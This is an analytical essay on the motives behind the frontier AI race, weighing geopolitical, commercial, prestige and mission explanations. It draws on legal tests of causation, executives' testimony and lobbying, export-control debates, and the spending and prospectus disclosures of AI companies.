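# What Drives the Frontier AI Race: Evidence on Geopolitical, Commercial and Prestige Motives

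## What would show that one motive matters more than another?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building the next ones. A few companies do most of that work. In the United States they are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent, Alphabet; Meta, which owns Facebook; and xAI, which makes Grok and is now part of the rocket company SpaceX. The best-known Chinese developers are DeepSeek, the e-commerce group Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). The Chinese field is wider and less settled. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens of Chinese ones.

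Governments take part as customers, as regulators and as rivals of one another. The US government buys AI for its military and uses export controls to limit the sale of advanced chips to China. China's State Council set out in 2017 to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The European Union and the United Kingdom have fewer developers and pursue their own aims.

What might slow these companies depends partly on why they are racing. Some people propose a joint project, in which several companies or states would replace their rival efforts with a single organisation that develops frontier AI. An all-American project could remove most of the reason to race if American companies are racing mainly against each other, but it might change very little if they are racing to keep the United States ahead of China.

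### Racing and the four motives

Racing means developing AI faster, or with less caution, than one would if no rival were close. A company that works fast is not racing in this sense if it would work just as fast alone. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a narrower definition, under which an actor races if its main goal in frontier development is to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) before anyone else. AGI here means AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. That definition of racing requires a finish line, but contributors to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, deny that AI competition has one. It also includes a motive. The broader definition leaves the motive open, which is necessary when the motive is what we are trying to find out.

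We can infer little about developers' motives from the fact that they are racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma between two developers. If neither races, each gets 3 points. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Racing scores higher whatever the other developer does (4 against 3, or 2 against 0), so both race and get 2 points each instead of 3. They reject this as a description of the real situation, but it shows why motives are hard to infer from behaviour. The points could stand for national security, profit or fame, and the developers would act the same way. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes this kind of trap among firms, in which every company invests less in safety than it would prefer and their relative positions hardly change.

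Knowing who is racing also doesn't show which motive matters more. The role-playing games in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) produced races only between companies, between companies backed by states, and directly between states. A state-backed company may be racing because it shares the state's goals or because it wants a government contract.

The geopolitical motive, one of four worth separating, is the wish for one's own state or bloc to lead another in AI, for security, power or influence. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts a 2024 essay along these lines by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argued that allied democracies should scale up quickly and keep the key chips from their rivals.

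The commercial motive is the desire for revenue, market share, investment or survival as a business. Chinese developers are a clear example, since they compete hard on price even as their models, and presumably their costs, grow (Chang, 2026, *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China's trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*).

The prestige motive is the wish to be first, or to be seen as best, apart from any money or security that brings. It rarely occurs alone. For example, the Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* attributes the Soviet-American space race to both national pride and security concerns. Stanford scholar Graham Webster told Transformer that Americans treat AGI as a "heroic narrative" in which one laboratory reaches the frontier and opens a new era.

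The mission motive is the belief that AI will do great good, or will be safer if one's own organisation builds it first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the reasoning but do not accept its conclusion. If well-behaved AGI would cure diseases, it is better to have it sooner. If researchers can learn to control powerful models only by studying them, a developer who cares about safety has a reason to stay at the frontier.

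### The counterfactual test

Courts have long had to decide who caused a harm when several people contributed to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, they usually apply the but-for test, asking whether the victim would have been harmed without the defendant's act. We can test an AI developer's motives the same way, by asking whether the developer would slow down if a particular rival or reward disappeared.

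Models would presumably keep improving without a race, so a motive's effect should be measured in months rather than as a yes or no. Courts face a similar problem when a harm would have happened anyway, and some have held that a cause must at least accelerate its effect. By that standard, a motive matters to the extent that it makes the next model arrive earlier or with less testing.

It is harder to say what it means for a motive to vanish. If the China motive vanished, that could mean that the Chinese government had lost interest in AI while DeepSeek went on selling cheap models, that Chinese companies had lost their chips, or that the two states had signed a treaty that each could check. An American developer might slow down in one of these cases and not in the others. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* (Levine, 2006) makes the same criticism of estimates of how many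 deaths obesity causes. The number of deaths averted would depend on whether people lost weight by eating differently or by liposuction, so the estimate has no clear meaning until someone names the intervention. Likewise, the claim that China matters a great deal means little until its author adds what would be different without China.

In a laboratory, researchers can specify exactly what they change. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) paired participants and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices earned more immediately and brought faster progress, but made a setback more likely if the player won or tied. The design lets researchers compare the effects of a rival's position, the risk itself and the player's own taste for risk. Researchers can't rerun OpenAI's last three years without Anthropic, so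 the evidence about real developers comes from occasions when a rival stumbled, a rule failed or someone proposed a pause, and other things changed each time too.

### Why the weights need not add up to 100%

The motives behind the AI race may not divide into shares that add up to 100%, such as 60% commercial, 30% geopolitical and 10% prestige. Epidemiologists calculate a similar figure for causes of disease, called the attributable fraction. It is the overall risk minus the risk among people without the exposure, divided by the overall risk. Levine points out that the fractions for different causes, taken one at a time, usually add up to more than 100%. If a heart attack required both high blood pressure and high cholesterol, removing either would have prevented it, so it counts toward both fractions.

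The weights that the but-for test gives to individual motives can also add up to less than their combined effect, even to zero. Suppose a developer would take 24 months to release its next model if it had no rivals, but actually takes 12. It is hurrying both because a domestic competitor is after the same customers and because its leaders fear a Chinese lead. Either motive alone would cut the time to 12 months, which is as fast as the supply of chips allows. Removing just one would therefore leave the time unchanged, so the but-for test gives each motive a weight of zero, even though together they account for the whole year saved.

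The table sets this invented case beside three others. In all four, the model takes 24 months with neither motive and 12 with both.

| How the motives combine | Months with the commercial motive only | Months with the geopolitical motive only | Weight of the commercial motive | Weight of the geopolitical motive | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each is enough alone | 12 | 12 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| They partly overlap | 14 | 18 | 50% | 17% | 67% |
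| Their effects simply add | 16 | 20 | 67% | 33% | 100% |
| Neither works without the other | 24 | 24 | 100% | 100% | 200% |

A motive's weight is the time the developer would lose without it, as a share of the 12 months saved. The weights add up to 100% if the motives' effects are additive, but there is no particular reason to expect them to be.

The case in the top row is known in law as the problem of the two fires. Two people each start a fire, the fires merge, and a house burns down that either fire would have destroyed alone. Under the but-for test, neither person caused the damage, a result that courts have found absurd. One alternative is the NESS test (for "necessary element of a sufficient set"), under which something is a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to bring about the harm. Each fire counts as a cause under this test, and so would each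 motive in the top row. The NESS test suits a historian who wants to explain the race. Anyone who wants to slow the race needs the but-for test, because they need to know what would happen if a motive went away. Removing one motive may change nothing unless another is removed too.

A motive that has no effect now can still become important if another motive disappears. Competition for customers might set the whole pace of AI development today while fear of China adds nothing, but that fear might take over if the competition ended. Evidence about what drives developers now would not show this.

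Defining a motive more broadly also increases its weight. Levine's example is that being over 15 would account for 100% of breast cancer if one counted it as a risk factor. Similarly, every frontier developer needs money for chips, even one whose founders care only about curing disease, so if any pursuit of money counts as a commercial motive, commercial motives will explain nearly everything. It is more useful to ask whether the developer would still race if its funding were secure.

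### Pushing forward and removing brakes

A motive can speed up a developer even if nobody there holds it, by leading others to block something that would have slowed the developer down. The law also has a model for this, called double prevention. If someone stops a lifeguard from saving a swimmer and the swimmer drowns, courts often treat that person as the cause of the death, even though they never touched the swimmer.

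Debates over regulation are one place to look for evidence of which motive matters more. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before release. Transformer reports that a campaign website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In January 2025 President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, and his adviser David Sacks defended the decision, arguing that the order had hampered American companies without considering whether China would do the same. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) goes further and suggests that officials might one day accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative seemed to be falling behind a rival.

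So a government can, for geopolitical reasons, block a law that would slow a company whose own motives are purely commercial. Without the foreign rival, the company might want to move just as fast, but legislators might pass the law. A researcher who looked only at companies would give the geopolitical motive no weight, and would be wrong about the race as a whole.

A motive can speed up the race by removing a restraint, but only if that restraint would otherwise have worked. If a bill would have failed anyway over its cost, or would have bound nobody, then the fear of China made no difference by defeating it. People may also appeal to a motive other than their own. A company that dislikes a rule because of its cost has good reason to talk to legislators about China. One Washington researcher described the custom to Transformer: "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".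 In such a case, the company acts from a commercial motive and the legislators it persuades act from a geopolitical one.

Commercial competition can also weaken the limits companies set for themselves. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

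### What each kind of evidence costs to fake

Developers know that others are trying to infer their motives, and they benefit more from some conclusions than from others. Scholars of international relations face the same problem with states, and they address it with the concept of costly signals. A brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines a costly signal as a statement or action that will hurt the sender politically, reputationally or financially if the sender fails to make good on it. Such signals can take the form of a public promise that is embarrassing to break (tying hands), money spent at the outset (sunk costs), payments due later (installment costs), or spending that the sender can partly recover depending on what it does next (reducible costs).

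*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States might reassure its adversaries, raises two cautions that also apply to companies. First, having to make a sacrifice deters companies from faking a motive only if the sacrifice is large relative to what they stand to gain, and a developer that expects to transform the world economy could make some large sacrifices for show. Second, aims and the people who hold them change, so what a company gave up for safety in 2023 is evidence of its aims then, not necessarily now.

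Public statements are the easiest evidence to produce, and they tend to be biased towards what the audience hopes or fears, so officials hear about China, investors about returns and recruits about the good of humanity. Statements that hurt the speaker deserve more trust. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that reassuring messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match the companies' commercial conduct or their stance on legislation. *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) already distinguished talk of a race from a race itself, and treated both as dangerous. A pledge commits the speaker a little more than a remark does, though perhaps not much more. OpenAI promised a fifth of its secured computing power to a team working on the control of very advanced AI; Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that it broke the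 promise, and in 2024 it disbanded the team.

Private records, such as emails, internal memos and off-the-record talk, come next. People have reason not to mislead their own colleagues, who would then work towards the wrong thing. The typical bias is selection, since litigants and leakers choose what the public sees. Private statements are also less reliable when the listener has something the speaker wants. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI privately told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch", Transformer reports. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites an Axios report that President Biden's officials were far blunter about beating China in private than in public, but a similar doubt applies because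 the private conversations were briefings to journalists.

A company could fake a reaction to a rival once by rushing out a product, cutting its prices or overpaying a researcher, but it is unlikely to do so every month. Evidence from such reactions is biased towards rivals that are near and visible. For example, a study of release dates will tend to detect commercial rivalry and miss geopolitical rivalry, because competitors launch products on particular days and governments mostly do not. Two companies may also release models in the same week by coincidence, for instance because both received the same chips in the spring.

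Spending is a costlier signal still, though not quite a sunk cost in CSET's sense, because a company that changes its mind can rent its data centres to others. It is also ambiguous, since the same building can serve paying customers, a national lead and a founder's vanity. Because accounts record revenue but not pride, interpretations tend to be biased towards commercial motives. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the survival of the free world was at stake in the race to AGI. He then started a hedge fund that invests mostly in energy, chips and data centres, and which Transformer reports is now worth more than $1.5 billion. Those investments are equally consistent with sincere belief in what he wrote and with an expectation of profit.

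A developer's response to a proposed slowdown is the hardest evidence to fake, provided that the developer gives something up, because it cannot recover lost time. This evidence also comes nearest to the counterfactual test, since a developer that sets a condition for stopping names the rival that matters to it, such as its American competitors or China. The choice of condition can introduce bias, however. A developer that demands a treaty nobody expects gives up nothing and makes its refusal to slow down look responsible, so the demand is no better evidence than any other public statement until somebody meets it.

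## What reasons do AI company leaders give, and to whom?

Public statements are weak evidence of motive because they are easy to make, but there are enough of them to compare. It would be revealing if a chief executive gave the public one reason and senators another, or brought up China mainly when asking for a favour.

### The leaders' own accounts

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic (2026) describes "powerful AI" as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone on a task for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies at once. He thinks it could be as little as one or two years away. He fears that a dictatorship might develop it first, and he calls blocking the sale of chips and chip-making tools to China perhaps the most important single step available.

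In the same essay, Amodei also blames money. He expects the commercial race between AI companies to intensify, and thinks this will make it harder to deal with the risk of models acting on their own unless legislation forces companies to act. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes a passage in which he calls AI "such a glittering prize" that civilisation will struggle to restrain it at all. This is awkward for the head of an AI company to write, so it deserves more trust than a flattering remark. However, it describes the industry as a whole and does not show how much faster Anthropic itself moves because of the money.

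Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, develops the geopolitical argument. Anthropic says that Chinese companies have the talent to compete but lack chips, and that they have stayed close to the frontier by evading export controls and by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It estimates the current American lead at several months or more, and thinks that stopping both practices could extend it to 12 to 24 months.

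Anthropic presents export controls as a way to reduce racing. It argues that if the United States and China were evenly matched, companies would feel pressure to release models sooner and test them less, and governments would hesitate to regulate. ChinaTalk, a publication on China and technology, asked Amodei in an interview how he could worry about races and still support export controls. He similarly replied that if the two sides were evenly matched, both would have every reason to keep going. But a two-year lead over DeepSeek would leave OpenAI and Google as close behind Anthropic as before, so the policy would relieve only the pressure on Anthropic that comes from China.

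In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind would be like Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen. He wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips among its members and denies them to adversaries. He wants the US government to require outside testing of the most powerful models and to be able to block their release, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft.

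Sam Altman of OpenAI put the mission first in his written testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee. He said that OpenAI "is not a normal company and never will be" and that it exists to make AGI benefit all of humanity (Altman, 2025, *Testimony of Sam Altman*). Two months earlier, OpenAI (2025) had a different emphasis in its submission to the White House, where it warned that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030.

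Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind argued in a company blog post he co-wrote in February 2025 that democracies should lead in a global competition over AI. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Abiri (2025) treats the post as part of Google's turn towards national security, during which the company dropped a 2018 pledge not to use AI for weapons. Elon Musk signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models, then launched xAI that July with the stated aim of understanding the universe.

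Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was publicly citing Chinese competition as early as 2018, when he testified to the Senate after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data. He argued that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors pull ahead. His prepared notes for the hearing, which Abiri cites, included the point that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Two years earlier, according to Transformer, he had jogged around Tiananmen Square while courting the Chinese government. Facebook's view of China may have changed in those two years, but its commercial prospects there and its troubles at home had changed too.

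The table sets out these statements with some others discussed below. A dash marks remarks that give a reason without a specific request.

| Speaker | Date | Audience | Reason given | Policy requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg | April 2018 | US Senate | Chinese companies would overtake American ones | No restrictions that slow American companies |
| Amodei | July 2023 | US Senate | A pause would hand power to adversaries | No pause in US development |
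| Musk | July 2023 | Public | Understanding the universe | – |
| Altman | December 2024 | Fox Business viewers | Adversaries will use AI, so the US must lead | – |
| Hassabis, with a colleague | February 2025 | Public | Democracies should lead | – |
| OpenAI | March 2025 | White House | China means to overtake the US by 2030 | Relief from state laws, access to copyrighted data, energy, government contracts, chip controls on China |
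| Google | March 2025 | White House | Policy will decide a global competition | Relief from state laws on frontier models |
| Anthropic | March 2025 | White House | China is building powerful AI with military uses | Government capacity to assess models, more energy |
| Altman | May 2025 | US Senate | AGI should benefit everyone; America should lead | Infrastructure, rules that do not slow companies |
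| Amodei | January 2026 | Public | Dictatorships and commercial pressure both make AI dangerous | Limited rules at first, no chips for China |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | Public and policymakers | Democracies must set the norms for AI | Tighter chip controls, action against distillation |
| Amodei | 2026 | Policymakers | AI will decide military and economic power | Binding tests, tighter chip controls, a coalition of democracies |

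### Does China come up more in Washington?

A clean test would compare what the same speaker told different audiences at the same time. Statements by OpenAI and Altman in the spring of 2025 come close, though both audiences were in Washington. In March, OpenAI responded to a White House request for ideas on its forthcoming AI Action Plan. Transformer counted more than 30 references to China in the submission, with at least one in every policy proposal. In May, Altman's opening remarks at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing titled "Winning the AI Race" did not mention China. He talked about ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users, a data centre he had just visited in Texas, and learning to program in an attic in St Louis.

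China came up in Altman's testimony when the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, asked each witness which country was winning. Altman replied that American models were the best, but that the lead was "not a huge amount of time". Cruz then asked how much it would harm the race if the government had to approve AI systems in advance, and Altman said it would be "disastrous". Lima-Strong (2025) notes in *Transcript* that Altman had openly embraced calls for regulation at another Senate hearing two years earlier. Two events in January 2025 may help explain why his position, or his presentation of it, changed. DeepSeek released its R1 model, which showed that China was closer than many Americans thought, and a president hostile to AI regulation took office in the same week.

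Officials often bring up competition with China themselves. Cruz had opened the hearing by saying that America had to beat China. The White House had requested submissions for its Action Plan under an executive order about sustaining American "global dominance" in AI, and OpenAI quoted the order at the top of its reply. NITRD, the federal office that helped collect the submissions, lists 10,068 of them. Just Security, a law and policy publication, compared a number of those from companies and research groups and found concern about China's progress in nearly every one. Because these organisations were all writing to the White House, their agreement is better evidence of what they expected it to want than of why any of them builds AI.

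Company representatives and lawmakers sometimes use exactly the same words. Cruz told the May hearing that "The country that leads in AI will shape the 21st-century global order". In December, Chhabra (2025) used the same sentence in testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Chhabra runs national security policy at Anthropic and previously advised President Biden's White House on technology.

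Company leaders were tying their work to American values before DeepSeek's breakthrough and Trump's second term. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analysed Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024 and identified a theme of "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies are doing necessary work to promote the country's culture, values and interests. Altman linked American values to freely developed AI by talking about small businesses, although large technology companies have a record of buying AI start-ups or hiring away their founders. The study covers only hearings, so it can't show whether the witnesses spoke differently elsewhere.

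Amodei's statements vary less with the audience. He warned about adversaries before the Senate in 2023 and on his own website in 2024. At Davos in January 2026 he compared chip sales to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". He does not always emphasize China when addressing Washington, either. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which is mostly about US policy, names China once, in the last of its five main sections, while Anthropic's 2028 paper is almost entirely about China. The documents' subjects explain this difference better than their audiences do.

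So OpenAI does seem to talk more about China when it sends the White House a list of requests, but executives don't do so every time they speak to officials. Even a perfect correlation wouldn't reveal the motive. Someone who wants a contract will mention China to the people who award contracts, and so will someone who is truly worried about China, because those people can do something about it. Altman's silence about China in his opening remarks is equally weak evidence that he doesn't care about it. We can learn from public statements which arguments a speaker expects to work and whether they stick to them, but not whether OpenAI would have released its next model any later if China had no AI industry.

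### What the companies ask for

In its submission, OpenAI cited competition with China to support several requests. State legislatures had introduced 781 AI bills that year, and the company asked for federal protection from state rules on frontier models in return for voluntary cooperation with the government. It argued that states could enforce such laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. It also asked for a broad right to train on copyrighted material, arguing that Chinese developers would use that material regardless and that without this right "the race for AI is effectively over". It proposed exemptions from environmental review to speed up power lines and data centres, saying that investment would otherwise go to projects backed by Beijing. It wanted the government to buy AI faster, and cited China's targets for official use. In a letter to the White House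 science office that October, OpenAI (2025) again linked the American lead to energy.

OpenAI would presumably have made these requests even without competition from China, because it would still want cheap power, government customers, fewer state laws and protection from copyright claims. Competition with China may make the requests more persuasive, or more urgent in the company's own eyes, but it isn't needed to explain them.

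OpenAI wanted to keep strict controls on chips for China and suggested extending them to the chips used for running models at scale and for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. For friendly countries, it wanted no national caps on computing power and a campaign to expand the market share of American AI. Only the China controls would close a market, and chip sellers would bear most of the direct cost.

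AI company leaders who invoke China don't always ask for lighter rules. Google did ask, in its Action Plan submission, for federal law to override state laws on frontier models, and linked this to national security. But Anthropic supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that require AI developers to disclose their safety practices, and Amodei now wants the government to be able to stop a model's release. He and Altman argue from much the same premise about China but ask for nearly opposite domestic policies.

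On chips, too, the companies disagree about what beating China requires, and their positions tend to match their commercial interests. In September 2025 Amodei said that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reports that Lisa Su, chief executive of the chipmaker AMD, disagreed. She accepted controls on the most advanced chips but saw an opportunity in spreading American technology around the world. Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips, has called export controls misguided and argued that America wins by sharing its technology. Chipmakers gain from selling to China, while Anthropic, which buys chips and competes with Chinese models, gains if its Chinese rivals can't get them.

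### The charge that industry sold the race

Some critics go further and say the industry promoted the idea of a race with China to get what it wanted. Abiri, who teaches law in China, collects official speeches, hearing testimony and corporate submissions to show how companies and politicians use the race as an argument against regulation. He calls this argument the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says it makes sense only if deregulation produces a lasting lead, regulation seriously slows innovation, and the resulting speed makes a country safer on balance. He rejects all three claims. Against the first, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two per cent in 13 months. He concludes that the argument persists because it suits companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who want a simple story.

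That conclusion about motive goes beyond the evidence. Abiri may be right that deregulation would not secure a lasting lead, but people can sincerely believe a bad argument. The shrinking gap makes a permanent American lead less plausible, but it also makes the fear of being overtaken more reasonable.

Transformer's investigation looks more directly at who benefited from the China argument. It draws on a forthcoming paper that its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had warned about the rhetoric of an AI race in 2018, and two others. They trace the argument through several years of advertisements, testimony and lobbying, and compare it with the contracts, appointments and donations of the people who made it. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. Scale won a $249 million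 defence contract in 2022. In 2025, Wang told President Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War". The American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran advertisements about the race with China while its head argued against a patchwork of state laws. A political fund launched by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman raised over $100 million to back candidates who favour the industry's agenda. The fund opposes policies that it thinks would help China gain superiority in AI.

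Ó hÉigeartaigh makes the strongest version of the claim, writing in a passage quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the story of a race to superintelligence and lasting dominance has been constructed and promoted almost entirely by "US-associated actors". A related passage in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* adds that the race to AGI that does exist is mostly between American companies.

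The investigation makes a good case that companies used the China argument and profited from policies the argument supported. It is less convincing on whether they created the argument. China did publish a plan for AI leadership in 2017, and a defence supplier would warn about foreign threats whether or not it believed in them. The evidence also consists mainly of cases that fit the investigation's thesis. Estimating how much the argument achieved would require comparing the success rates of requests that invoked China and similar requests that did not.

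Other scholars give governments a larger role. In a review of writing on the "AI cold war", He and Heeks attribute the framing largely to state actors and policy commentators who see AI as a matter of national security. They list the charge that the framing serves technology firms and defence contractors as one of several criticisms. Abiri himself finds that Chinese leaders also describe AI as a contest and relax rules that might slow it down, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the framing originated almost entirely in the United States.

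Transformer also discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, has close links with Anthropic, once gave OpenAI $30 million and supported two of the research centres that shaped Biden's policy of restricting China's access to chips. The article names the funder among the influences it criticises, which counts somewhat in the article's favour.

### The reply from early belief and costly positions

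Defenders of the executives can point out that some of them held these views before they were fashionable. That rules out the theory that those executives adopted the views to please the current White House, but it doesn't rule out a financial motive. In July 2023, Amodei told the Senate that AI would pose extraordinarily grave threats to national security within two or three years, and that an American pause would only hand power to adversaries. He has said much the same since, under two administrations with different policies, but Anthropic already had a product to sell when he testified. Altman privately warned intelligence officials in 2017, well before ChatGPT, but his warning accompanied a request for billions of dollars.

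Leaders' statements are better evidence of their motives when they risk harming their own company. At Davos, Amodei criticised chip sales to China, which the Trump administration had allowed and which benefit Nvidia, described in Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) as a major investor in his company. An executive concerned only with good relations would have kept quiet. But if the sales stopped, Nvidia would lose the revenue, while Anthropic would face weaker Chinese competitors and might find it easier to buy chips itself. Action against distillation would also protect Anthropic's models from cheap imitation. The Decoder reports that critics accuse the company of stoking fear to limit competition, and that others point to its $200 million contract with the Pentagon.

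Amodei's call for binding tests is harder to explain as self-interest, because the government could use the power he proposes to block Anthropic's own models. If he wanted only to hold back Chinese rivals, he could have asked for tight chip controls and light rules at home, as OpenAI did in 2025. He asked instead for tight chip controls and binding tests, as one would expect from someone who thinks that AI is dangerous and that China must not lead in it. A cynic could answer that a rule binding every American developer would not set Anthropic back against OpenAI, and that a rich company can afford tests that would burden a small one. Anthropic has promised substantial money to promote its testing proposal, but the tests will not delay its work unless Congress requires them.

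## Who pays for frontier AI, and what return do they expect?

A large data centre costs billions of dollars, and whoever pays for it usually expects something in return. In the United States, nearly all the money for frontier AI comes from big technology companies, private investors and paying customers. Their expectations put pressure on developers, whatever the developers believe.

### Spending, commitments and announcements

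The largest sums are capital expenditure, or spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and chips. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than $210 billion on these assets in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. That brought their total for the first nine months to over $515 billion. They have raised their full-year spending forecasts by roughly $80 billion since January.

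| Company | 2026 forecast, as of January | 2026 forecast, as of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion |

Microsoft had expected to spend $175 billion, but cut the figure in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

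Only part of this money goes to frontier AI. Amazon's figure includes warehouses, and all four companies build data centres that also run ordinary cloud services. The financial data company FactSet reached a higher total of nearly $800 billion for the big cloud companies by including finance leases and customer prepayments, according to EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026).

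The four companies once paid for such projects mostly out of profits from advertising, shopping and software. According to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), they now also borrow and sell shares, and Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for AI. Their shareholders are uneasy. Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion in market value after its October results, in which it kept its spending forecast despite slower advertising growth, according to InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026). Microsoft had better news about returns, as revenue from its Azure cloud business rose 48% in a year.

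OpenAI is private, so less is known about its finances. The journalist Ed Zitron made its audited accounts for 2025 public. They showed revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, Adding It Up*). In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion and said its revenue was about $2 billion a month. Reports later emerged that it had missed internal revenue and user targets. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, responded that it was seeing a "vertical wall of demand" (The Next Web, *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*).

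Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion (Anthropic, 2026). It went public in November and raised more than $81.3 billion, the most any company has initially raised in an IPO, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026).

People often quote these sums alongside much larger ones that nobody has yet paid. The table separates them.

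| Sum | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| $515 billion | Capital expenditure by the four big companies, January–September 2026 | Spent |
| $18.8 billion | Anthropic's computing and infrastructure, January–September 2026 | Spent |
| $720–740 billion | Capital expenditure by the four big companies, all of 2026 | Forecast |
| $895 billion | Anthropic's purchases and leases, running to 2045 | Contracts, some of which it can cancel |
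| $1.4 trillion | OpenAI's computing over eight years | Altman's own total of commitments, November 2025 |
| $500 billion | Stargate data centres over four years | Announcement, January 2025 |

Adding the rows together would count some money twice, because Anthropic's promised payments to Google for computing help fund the data centres in Google's capital expenditure. Commitments can also shrink. By February 2026, CNBC reported, OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of computing costs by 2030, a much smaller plan than Altman's, though over a shorter period than his eight years. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or up to $45 billion in all, but either side can leave with 90 days' notice, according to the investment firm InterCapital. Anthropic's firm commitment at any given moment is therefore about three months' payments, or $3.75 billion.

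### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic filed its prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public, on 26 October 2026 and added third-quarter results a week later. Investors can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus, so it deserves more trust than a speech. But it is biased towards warnings. Lawyers list every risk they can think of, because omitting one can cost far more than including it.

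Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in all of 2025 and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to a profile by the research firm Sacra (2026). About 79% of the 2026 revenue came from customers who pay based on usage, and the rest came from subscriptions. Over the previous 12 months, about 11,900 customers who each spent at least $100,000 supplied 74% of revenue, and about 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. The five largest customers accounted for roughly a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, but none accounted for more than a tenth. Existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year before.

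Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the share sale. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, observes that it had spent very little of the $141 billion it had raised. It reported a net loss of $104 billion over nine months, but $94 billion of that is an accounting effect. As Anthropic became more valuable, so did the notes that investors can convert into its shares, and it had to record the increase as a loss. Its operating loss was $1.3 billion.

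Anthropic has committed to spend far more than it has in cash. Its amended prospectus lists $895.4 billion in commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). About half of that falls before 2031. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) examined seven contracts worth $630 billion in the original filing and found that Anthropic could not cancel 70% of them by value. Customers had contracted to buy only $13.8 billion of future services. Anthropic's total commitments are about 65 times that amount, though they cover a much longer period.

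Several of those suppliers are also rivals. Google invests in Anthropic, rents it computing power, sells Claude through its cloud and competes with it through Gemini. SpaceX, another supplier, owns the rival developer xAI. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a passage from The Register that counts Anthropic's dependence on these suppliers among its weaknesses. Google also earns money when Anthropic grows, which complicates the idea of a race between American companies.

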